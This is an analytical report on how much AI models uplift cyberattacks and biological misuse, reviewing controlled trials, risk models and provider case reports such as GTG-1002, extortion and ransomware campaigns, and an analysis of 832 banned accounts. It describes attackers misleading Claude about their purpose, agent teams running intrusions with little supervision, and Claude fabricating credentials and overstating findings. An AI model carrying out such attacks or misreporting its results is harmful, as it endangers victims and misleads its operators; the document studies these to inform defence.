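New techniques still matter because they can get past existing defences, which is why Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, included novelty among the factors that determine the impact of AI misuse. They also counted whether a tool lets less skilled people carry out attacks that used to require expertise. Such a tool can add a lot of harm even if every technique is old.

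### When an actor uses AI at every step

Accounts of AI-assisted attacks often invite the following argument:

1. The actor used AI at every step of the attack.
2. The attack succeeded.
3. Therefore, AI made the attack possible.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an actor who could have managed without AI might also use it at every step. The argument also requires the premise that at least one essential step would have been impossible for the actor without AI.

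The case of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor, shows why this premise needs checking. Anthropic wrote that the actor used AI "at every point in their operations", from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also said that its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, the group widely blamed for the 2020 SolarWinds breach of US government agencies. If that link is right, these spies could break into government networks long before they had Claude. AI probably saved them time and labour, especially because their AI agents automatically rebuilt any malware that security products had detected. That is a serious problem for defenders, but it doesn't mean that the spying depended on AI.

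The premise is more plausible for less experienced actors. Anthropic wrote that some campaigns by lone hackers would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. If so, AI probably made those campaigns possible for the people who ran them. But Anthropic did not measure this, for example by comparing the campaigns with what the same hackers had managed the year before.

Uplift also depends on which steps the model improves. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, all of which must succeed, the attacker has a 90% chance at each of four easy steps and a 10% chance at the hard one, so the whole attack succeeds about 6.6% of the time. If AI makes all four easy steps certain, the attack still succeeds only 10% of the time. If AI instead improves only the hard step, raising its chance to 50%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time. An actor who used AI at a single step could therefore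 get more uplift than one who used it at four.

Phishing may be a real example of a model helping with a step that was already easy. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no wave of new attacks in the early figures, though many people had expected one after ChatGPT made fluent emails easy to produce from November 2022. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, and an industry group saw attacks drop suddenly that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. The difficulty of writing emails had probably not been holding phishers back. The evidence is only suggestive, since attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

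AI can also make it worthwhile to carry out an attack that was already possible. A criminal might know how to carry out an attack with ten people but never try it because their wages would exceed what it would earn. Checking for this kind of uplift requires figures for costs and earnings, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommended adding to AI evaluations.

### Why case reports seldom establish a baseline

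A case report describes one operation carried out with AI, and investigators can't rerun it without the model. To estimate what would have happened in that case, they would need to know how skilled the actor was, what other tools and helpers were available, and how long similar work used to take. The provider's records don't include most of that information.

Conversations with a model contain some clues about uplift. OpenAI judged that the phishing group was technically competent but unsophisticated, because its members discussed the details of encrypting their traffic and then used a simple fixed key. The group also researched whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company's model, could automate more of its phishing, so it was considering at least one other model. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead with that plan. These clues suggest that ChatGPT's uplift over the next-best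 option was limited, but they aren't enough to quantify it.

"We found no evidence of novel capabilities" is a weaker claim than a finding that the model added little. In the malware developer's case, for example, OpenAI could not tell how much the model sped up the work.

### Controlled trials in hacking

Researchers can establish a baseline directly by running a trial in which they randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

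Early evaluations mostly tested models by themselves. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 questions that an attacker might ask during an operation, based on ATT&CK techniques and phrased without obvious malice. They put these to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models agreed to help at least 90% of the time, but their accuracy ranged from 33% for Gemini to 55% for Claude. They judged that chatbots posed only a moderate risk as hacking assistants, because they sped up known techniques but still required technical knowledge. The study didn't measure uplift, since nobody attempted the tasks without a model, and its conclusion applied to chatbots that are now about two years old.

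In May 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues published a much larger trial with human participants, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They recruited 157 people, from novices to the technically trained, and half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish.

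The trial found little clear uplift. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference, like most of the others, was not statistically significant. The models helped novices most with the opening questions of each attack, perhaps because they taught some basics or encouraged people to keep going. Safeguards also hindered participants with AI, half of whom had at least one request refused.

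These results went out of date almost immediately. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND, which also ran the earlier trial, gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set for less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people intervened only to deal with frozen processes. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had often failed the same challenges after eight hours.

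The follow-up had no human participants, so it was not another randomised trial. It also replaced both the older models with newer ones and the chatbots with an agent, so it is unclear which change mattered more. But the gap is too large to dismiss. In the first trial, novices without AI almost never solved the harder challenges, and now anyone able to install Claude Code apparently could. That makes Anthropic's claim about lone hackers considerably more believable.

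These challenges did not include defenders who notice an attack and respond, so real attacks should be harder. It is also difficult to make tests that stay hard for the models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built.

### What biology trials add

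Biology trials show how much the result can depend on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a study of computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

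Laboratory work gave a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks of tasks that modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had leading models with their safety classifiers turned off. Four of the people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without.

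So few people finished that this result doesn't prove the models were useless. The data are compatible with anything from a large drop in the completion rate to a rate more than two and a half times as high. People with models tended to get further through the procedures, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty was wide and included no benefit.

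One explanation for the poor results was that laboratory work depends on practical skills that people can't learn from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compared participants' conversations with their lab notebooks for one task and found another explanation, that the models had often given wrong advice. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 29 used them with the right method in the lab. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the practical barrier was probably lower than it had first seemed. Newer models no longer made several of the same mistakes, so the trial's results are not grounds for reassurance about the models of late 2026.

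Earlier trials were often much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with 30 experts and another with eight participants, neither of which found clear evidence of uplift. Trials that small can easily miss a real benefit by chance.

Trials in which people use a model may also understate what the model can do. In the study of computer-based problems, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests the novices did not use the models' full capabilities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI, with the uncertainty in each. The score for AI alone has become more important now that an actor can hand a whole task to an agent.

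### Comparing an actor with its earlier self

Trial participants are volunteers, and few resemble professional criminals or spies. Another approach is to follow one real actor and compare its work with and without AI. This keeps the actor's goals and skills roughly the same, if little else changes.

*Generative propaganda* examines DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators copied some articles whole from other media and used AI to rewrite others. Researchers could estimate uplift by comparing the two kinds of article, or the site's output before and after its operators adopted AI. Either comparison is more informative than a count of AI-written articles, because the count would include articles that the operators could have copied instead.

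This method can still mislead. An operation might adopt AI in the same month that it gets a bigger budget or a major news event brings it more readers. Hackers also improve with practice. The comparison is more convincing if the change happens soon after the actor adopts the model, affects only the work the model does, and doesn't appear among similar actors that didn't adopt it.

### Quantitative risk models

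Neither method shows how much harm AI adds across all attackers. A risk model tries to estimate this by breaking the total into parts:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

In the example, only the number of attempts changed, but AI could affect all four factors. Because the factors are multiplied together, a 50% rise in each would make the expected harm about five times as large.

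In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they first estimated the harm without meaningful help from AI, mainly using data from before attackers widely adopted it. They used ATT&CK to divide each attack into steps, then estimated how AI would change each factor based on AI models' scores on two hacking benchmarks. Finally, they ran simulations to carry the uncertainty in each estimate through to the total.

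The models indicated uplift in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of it. Murray and colleagues divided the uplift into a higher chance of success, more attacks and the ability to attack larger or better-defended targets. These categories are more useful than a single judgment about novelty because each can call for a different response. For example, better spam filters may help against a large volume of ordinary phishing but do little for a power company that new attackers are now able to target.

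The seven-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Murray and colleagues deliberately left out scenarios where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario. Language models playing experts estimated it in the others, with one human reviewer checking for implausible values. Neither benchmark tested social engineering, the manipulation of people that many attacks depend on. The researchers advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

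The exercise was more successful at showing where better data would help. The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often they would strike, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. AI companies can supply some of the missing data because they can count the accounts involved and often see the list of targets. Aguirre and colleagues recommended that AI companies and security teams build a shared database linking misuse of models to real-world attacks.

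## Cyber campaigns: how much of the work the model did

The published hacking cases range from asking a chatbot to fix code to giving an agent a target and leaving it to work. To judge the danger, it therefore helps to know which tasks the model carried out and which ones people still had to do themselves, because we can tell little from the use of AI alone.

### Levels of autonomy

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a range of autonomy, from conversation to operations that ran for hours or days with little supervision. The range divides roughly into four levels.

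| Level | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Answers questions and writes code | Run the code and carry out the attack |
| Directed execution | Runs commands on victims' systems | Choose each target and direct the work |
| Orchestration | Plans and carries out a chain of steps, often by giving tasks to other agents | Set goals, approve important steps and review results |
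| Unattended operation | Completes a whole task with nobody supervising | Set it up beforehand and collect the results |

These levels fit single tasks better than whole campaigns. Anthropic put the Russian espionage actor GTG-20006 near the middle of the range because a person made each decision about whom to attack. But the actor also used scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with nobody involved.

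More autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and wrote that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises it reported, though it did not say which ones. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an earlier case in which Claude mainly assisted a Chinese hacker who spent nine months attacking critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The hacker used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst, across 12 of the 14 tactics in ATT&CK, and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and systems for managing agriculture.

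By contrast, a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 used thirteen agents to collect information on a schedule without supervision. Much of this information was public, such as military publications and government contract notices. This was the most autonomous part of the group's work and probably among the least harmful, though the group did serious harm elsewhere.

Autonomy matters mainly because it makes attacks cheaper. Anthropic argued that this lets criminals profit from targets that were previously not worth the effort. If so, greater autonomy should lead to more attacks, including on small organisations, even if the most severe attacks do not become more harmful.

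### Models as coding assistants

ScopeCreep, a malware operation that OpenAI reported in June 2025, is a clear example of assistance. A Russian-speaking developer hid malware in a copy of a popular tool that adds a crosshair to the screen in video games. The malware could steal saved passwords and login sessions from anyone who downloaded the copy. ChatGPT helped the developer write and debug parts of the malware and set up the servers that controlled it. The developer did everything else, including putting the pieces together and publishing the result.

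The developer opened a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to the malware and then abandoned the account, but OpenAI still detected the activity. When asking for help, the developer pasted faulty code and error messages into ChatGPT, which let OpenAI see the malware and the servers behind it. OpenAI banned the accounts, and the company hosting the code took it down. Copies had already turned up on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, so the malware was probably in use. OpenAI found no sign that it had spread widely and judged its main features "not particularly novel".

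A ransomware seller in the UK seems to have depended heavily on Claude. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller, whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004, had been advertising it on criminal forums since at least January 2025 for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not write the encryption or fix complicated faults without Claude.

Claude's role was still assistance, since it wrote software that other people would have to use. Anthropic banned the account after the products went on sale. It examined the ransomware and considered it capable, but did not report how many people bought it or whether any of them attacked anyone. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much harm resulted, though it is good evidence that someone with few skills could produce ransomware.

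### The extortion campaign of 2025

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands as well as write them. In the same August 2025 report, Anthropic described a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, worked inside victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. It also studied victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal extorted victims by threatening to publish their data, rather than by locking it. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts after the thefts and did not say whether anyone had paid.

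Anthropic has described the human role in this campaign in two ways. In August it wrote that Claude Code made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to get into a network and which data to take. In November, when it called a newer campaign a significant escalation, it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier one. These descriptions give quite different impressions, but both could be true, because someone can direct an operation and still leave many choices to an agent. The campaign seems best labelled as directed execution with some orchestration.

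### GTG-1002

The newer campaign was espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and later wrote the name as GTG-10002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

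The operators began by entering a target. Software they had built then used Claude to divide the attack into smaller tasks, hand them to other copies of Claude and track the results. The copies surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, they tested stolen credentials and sorted data by its value as intelligence. The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

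People had to approve Claude's move from reconnaissance to a break-in, its use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and its final choice of which data to take. This was orchestration, since the model ran the chain of steps and people controlled a few important points.

#### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At their peak, requests arrived several times a second, faster than anyone could type, which is good evidence that software was sending them. This evidence gives less support for a specific percentage, and Anthropic did not explain what it had counted.

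The answer depends on the unit. Anthropic gave timings for two parts of the operation:

- In a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.
- In a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

In these two examples, people did about 1% to 14% of the work measured by time, but a much larger share measured by decisions, because they could stop the attack at each approval. Counting separate actions would make Claude's share look even larger than measuring time does. But by that count, an ordinary scanning program, which can check thousands of addresses without AI, would also have done nearly all the work in many older attacks.

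The estimate also leaves out the work of choosing targets and building the software that ran Claude. Claude seems to have done most of the breaking in and searching for data, while people still made the decisions that mattered most to them.

#### False claims of success

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

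These errors may help explain why so few of the roughly 30 attacks are known to have succeeded. But government agencies and large technology companies are hard targets for anyone, and Anthropic did not compare the campaign with similar attacks run by people.

#### When Anthropic intervened

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. By then the group had stolen data from some victims. Anthropic also saw signs that the operators had given other teams access to victims' networks for longer-term spying. If so, banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the networks.

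### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic presented this campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, independent researchers soon questioned the evidence, how new the campaign was, and whether a model could have done so much.

#### Missing evidence

heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* covered a complaint by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. He was right, and Anthropic did not name the victims either. Outsiders could not confirm that the attacks had happened as described.

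The critics' best point was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, though these would have settled only part of the argument. They can help a victim confirm a break-in, but they can't show how much of the work Claude did. Only the conversations and commands Anthropic recorded could show that, and Anthropic published only a summary of them.

Anthropic has since become more open about the traces attackers leave. Its September 2026 report included indicators for several groups, including GTG-20006, whose hotel attacks Microsoft had also described. But its estimate for GTG-1002 still rests on evidence that only Anthropic has seen in full.

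#### Old techniques

Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed the announcement as a marketing stunt, according to heise online. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* summarised a related view that the campaign only confirmed what security professionals already knew, which is that AI speeds up attacks.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its model sound powerful, and it ended its account by recommending that defenders use AI too. That is a reason to check its claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. The company also volunteered facts that weakened the story, including Claude's errors and the group's heavy reliance on ordinary open-source tools.

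Anthropic gives its fullest answer on novelty in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later analysis of banned accounts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) agreed that GTG-1002's techniques did not set the group apart, but they considered it new that an agent had linked reconnaissance, break-ins and theft into one operation and made decisions as it went.

The two sides mostly agreed about the techniques but disagreed about whether automating them mattered. Anthropic's argument is stronger, because familiar methods do more harm when a small team can use them against many organisations at once. The critics were still right that defenders already knew how to stop many of those methods.

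#### Whether the model could have done it

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about the share of the work that Anthropic attributed to Claude. According to TechRadar, one sceptic, Dan Tentler, objected that the attackers would have to be getting results from AI models that nobody else was getting.

That was a reasonable objection in November 2025, when many security professionals found the models unreliable. But the attackers had the same trouble. Claude invented credentials, and most of the attackers' known targets are not among the confirmed intrusions. The attackers could tolerate many failures because Claude was doing the repetitive work.

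Others have since got similar results. In RAND's 2026 test, Claude Code solved simulated attacks with almost no expert help. RAND used newer models, so its test doesn't prove that GTG-1002 achieved the same thing in 2025, but it does make Tentler's objection a much weaker reason to doubt the campaigns reported in 2026.

The broad claim about GTG-1002 now looks believable because Google, using its own evidence, has found attacks with similar or greater autonomy. The 80% to 90% figure is still one company's estimate, not a measurement.

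### How the method spread

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated. One reason is that attackers no longer have to build the necessary software. Security companies use agent frameworks for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Some of these frameworks are free to download. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published in October, warned that threat actors were using such tools for intrusions at machine speed.

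The cases below used different amounts of automation, and the people involved kept different parts of the work for themselves.

#### Russian spies who chose each target

GTG-20006 used AI throughout its operations. Claude set up phishing campaigns, ran commands on victims' systems and organised what it stole. People decided whom to attack, but otherwise the human operator stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

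Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. This count includes organisations that appeared only in the actor's planning or reconnaissance, so it is not a count of victims, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the campaign as having "hit" more than 20.

The confirmed thefts happened before Anthropic cut off the actor's access. The actor stole email from at least eight organisations, the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let it target guests with ties to Ukraine.

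This is probably the clearest case of an operation that did severe harm while people kept close control of the targeting. Automation sped up the spies' work, but the campaign was valuable to them because they chose to target ministries, drone makers and former officials.

#### Students who built an automated research programme

GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations. Its members, who probably lived in Changsha, China, included two undergraduates studying computing. Thirteen of the group's AI agents collected information, while others searched for weaknesses in security products or surveyed the networks of foreign governments. A lead agent often divided a job among many others, and the agents used saved records to resume work where they had stopped.

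People built and maintained these systems, read the results and were more directly involved in carrying out intrusions. They took students' personal data from an education technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and got into a retailer's live systems. Anthropic banned the accounts only after these intrusions.

One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product by testing them in its own laboratory, so at least part of the research worked. Anthropic did not say how many of the possible zero-days were real. Some may not have been, because Claude also reported discoveries to GTG-1002 that turned out to be worthless.

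#### Criminals who gave agents general goals

The ShinyHunters affiliates that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014 often gave an agent a goal, such as getting any valuable data they could reach with a stolen password. The agent then explored the victim's systems, wrote the programs it needed and kept working until it had finished. Anthropic says that in many cases the criminals may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

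Their victims included a technology company that lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. The criminals put stolen files on a public website to press the company to pay. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work".

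These affiliates did not all use Claude the same way. In another attack, which reached the data of thousands of organisations through one software supplier, Claude helped the criminal understand the supplier's systems and build tools for copying data. This use was closer to assistance and directed execution, yet the attack reached far more organisations than the 34-hour theft. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the affiliates and worked with victims to repair the damage, but the criminals had already taken much of the data.

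#### A hacktivist working alone

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, tracked 42 target organisations and broke into at least 14. The hacker wrote software to manage a team of AI agents. The agents examined targets before and after each break-in, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The hacker chose the political targets and decided what to do with the stolen data.

Claude also helped the hacker develop and test an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software. The attack worked against at least four victims. The stolen data included a mailbox of 15,000 messages and application records for students, some of them children. The hacker also tampered with one victim's backups in a way that could reinfect its systems if it restored them.

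One in three is a high success rate, but it can't be fairly compared with GTG-1002's because the two actors attacked different kinds of organisation, and the 42 are only the targets that Anthropic could identify. The amount of work is more striking than the success rate. One person ran dozens of attacks and built the search service for the stolen data before Anthropic's ban.

#### The six-hour campaign

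Google's credential-harvesting case came closer to running unattended. A criminal, apparently seeking money, first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that the attacker then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to assemble a team of agents. The agents searched for further targets, collected credentials and dealt with technical problems, all without an operator. They compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other people and organisations.

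Google reported the case in September 2026. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours, with little manual input, as Mitchell noted. That time probably doesn't include all the preparation, because the agents followed instruction files that somebody had prepared in advance, according to ITPro. The attacker also needed the first break-in, which the published accounts don't attribute to the AI.

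Even so, the case makes it harder to dismiss reports of autonomous attacks as an AI company exaggerating what its own model can do. Google's Mandiant investigators traced this campaign from the victim's side, so they had evidence of what the agents did outside the chatbot. They investigated after the thefts, and Google gave no figure for the attacker's earnings or the losses of the people whose credentials were stolen.

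#### Attacks with nobody in control

The framework Google reported in November 2026 attacked known flaws without human input. Otto (2026) identified it as "exploit_agent" in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

The system ran unattended, at least once the attack had begun, though people had still decided to build or obtain it and to use it. It also left a lot of evidence behind. Otto reported Google's view that such tools give up stealth for speed. That may suit a criminal who needs only a few minutes to copy a password database better than a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year.

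Full automation also suggests that attackers are getting around a problem that hampered GTG-1002, which had to check Claude's output for false claims by hand. By 2026, several groups had automated at least some of the checking. GTG-10007's agents tested their work on copies of the target product, and GTG-50029's agents reviewed one another's findings. Agents can still make false claims, but these slow an attacker down much less if software can discard them before anyone reads them.

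### Whether sophisticated attacks need sophisticated attackers

Anthropic summed up its 2026 cyber cases by claiming that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop reported this as meaning that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Some of the people in the published cases fit that description better than others.

| Case | Evidence about the people's skill | Support for the claim |
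|---|---|---|
| ScopeCreep | Knew the inner workings of Windows | None |
| GTG-5004, ransomware seller | Apparently could not write or repair the difficult parts | Strong on skill, weak on harm |
| GTG-2002, extortion | One criminal, who supplied preferred methods | Partial |
| GTG-1002, espionage | State-sponsored, well resourced and professionally coordinated | None |
| GTG-20006, espionage | Behaved like Russian state spies | None |
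| GTG-10007, students | Two studied computing, and one had worked as an intern at a security company | Weak |
| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters affiliates | Linked to an established criminal group, but often relied on AI to understand victims' systems | Partial |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist | One person of unknown training | Partial |
| Google's six-hour case | Training unknown | Unclear |

The ransomware seller is the best example of an unskilled person doing skilled work. Even in this case, the evidence comes from what the seller asked Claude to do, and people sometimes ask a model for help with things they could do themselves. Still, Anthropic saw the seller struggle with enough different problems that the seller probably did depend on Claude.

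The students are a much weaker example than they sound. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. An undergraduate with that background may be inexperienced but is hardly an amateur. Anthropic did not describe the training of the group's other members.

The skill of the ShinyHunters affiliates is harder to judge. One of them exposed a server address and several access codes, which suggests poor discipline but not necessarily an inability to break into networks. ShinyHunters was already well established, so its affiliates had proven methods to copy. AI seems to have replaced some of the knowledge they would have needed about each victim, but not everything they knew about crime.

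In the hacktivist case, Anthropic wrote that AI could turn "low-level" activists into something like advanced state hackers, but it did not say how skilled this hacker was before using AI. The published facts fit an experienced programmer with political motives as well as they fit a beginner.

The cases support the narrower claim that one person, or a small group, can now do an amount of hacking that used to take a team. GTG-2002, GTG-50014 and GTG-50029 are all evidence of this, and Google's six-hour case probably is too. The reduction in labour is easier to establish than the reduction in skill because investigators can count accounts, targets and hours but usually have to guess what a person knows.

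Anthropic's own reports cast doubt on its claim that these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. By the summer of 2025, GTG-2002 was already using an agent to attack at least 17 organisations, apparently alone. The claim is more convincing as a comparison with hackers who had no AI. It also does not show how much the newer models improved on those available in 2025.

Evidence from outside the case reports, such as RAND's test, makes the stronger claim about skill more plausible, though RAND's simulations left out defenders. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of an actor's risk score, but those scores measure how worrying an actor's use of AI is, not whether the attacks succeed.

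Some people with little training can therefore probably now carry out attacks that they couldn't have managed before, but the published cases don't show how common this is. The cases give more reason to worry about people who already have some skill, because those people can recognise a promising result, correct an agent that has gone wrong and decide which stolen data is worth money.

This also affects how investigators identify attackers. Anthropic argued that sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an operation. That makes sense for scale, since dozens of simultaneous attacks no longer imply a large organisation. But attackers' choice of targets can still help identify them. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russian state espionage partly because the actor repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and military drone technology, which an ordinary criminal would have had less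 reason to do.

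## What 832 banned accounts show

Companies publish the individual cases that stand out, so these don't show what most hackers ask a model to do. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published an analysis of a wider group, the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks, and few used Claude to move around inside a victim's network. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

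That increase could come from changes in the attackers, in Claude or in what Anthropic was able to catch. Telling these apart requires a closer look at how Anthropic chose and scored the accounts.

### How Anthropic chose and coded the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned other accounts for cyber misuse that year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to show which techniques the user wanted help with. The company did not say how many it left out.

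For each account, Anthropic summarized the user's activity, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

An observation seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once. The average account has 16.7 observations and the median account used 16 techniques, so repeated uses can't have added much to the total. Someone who asked Claude for one phishing email may therefore count the same as someone who asked for thousands.

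The need for detail probably affected which accounts got into the study. Hackers who use agents leave a much fuller record than those who ask a chatbot two or three questions, and about 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Many hackers may prefer Claude Code, but some who used the chatbot may have left too little detail to be included.

The study also treats each account as a separate actor. Someone who rotated through 29 accounts, as one actor in Bangladesh did, could be counted as 29 actors, each showing only part of that person's work.

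### What the users wanted

The most common uses were building malicious software and keeping it hidden. The categories below overlap because most accounts used many techniques.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mainly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
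| Disabling or getting around security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement, from one computer to others in the same network | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement. Four tactics that usually come late in an attack (lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, exfiltration and damaging systems) made up 8.7% of all observations. Guru and colleagues concluded that most actors use AI to prepare attacks and that far fewer use it to make decisions inside a network they have entered.

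The table may seem to contradict this, since more than half of the accounts used Claude to collect data from victims' computers. The likely explanation is that the data include both people who had the model write code for a technique and people who had an agent carry it out. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecoms company, explains this about an earlier version of the same dataset, which Verizon worked on with Anthropic and which had 793 actors and a median of 15 techniques. A request for password-stealing malware could therefore count as data collection even if nobody ever ran the program.

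This also changes what the median of 16 techniques means. A single request could produce malware that disguises itself, switches off security software, searches for passwords and sends them to its owner, and that would count as several techniques. Guru and colleagues wrote that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a well-resourced and technically mature operation. That comparison is fair only if hackers five years ago were also credited with everything their software could do.

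The same problem may help explain why skilled and unskilled actors looked so similar. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least-skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic took this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That is probably part of the reason, but a beginner who asks for a program with many features would be counted as using many techniques whether or not the program worked.

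### The ARiES score

Anthropic rated each account with the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- **Threat (0 to 35):** how clear the actor's bad intentions are, how skilled they seem and what they do to avoid detection, along with other intelligence about them.
- **Vulnerability (0 to 35):** how capable the model is of enabling the harm, and how risky the interface is. The API and agentic coding tools score highest because they can automate actions.
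- **Impact (0 to 30):** the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators.

The total puts an account in one of four tiers: low, medium, high or critical.

#### Why the parts are added

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but ARiES is meant to help defenders decide which cases deserve attention.

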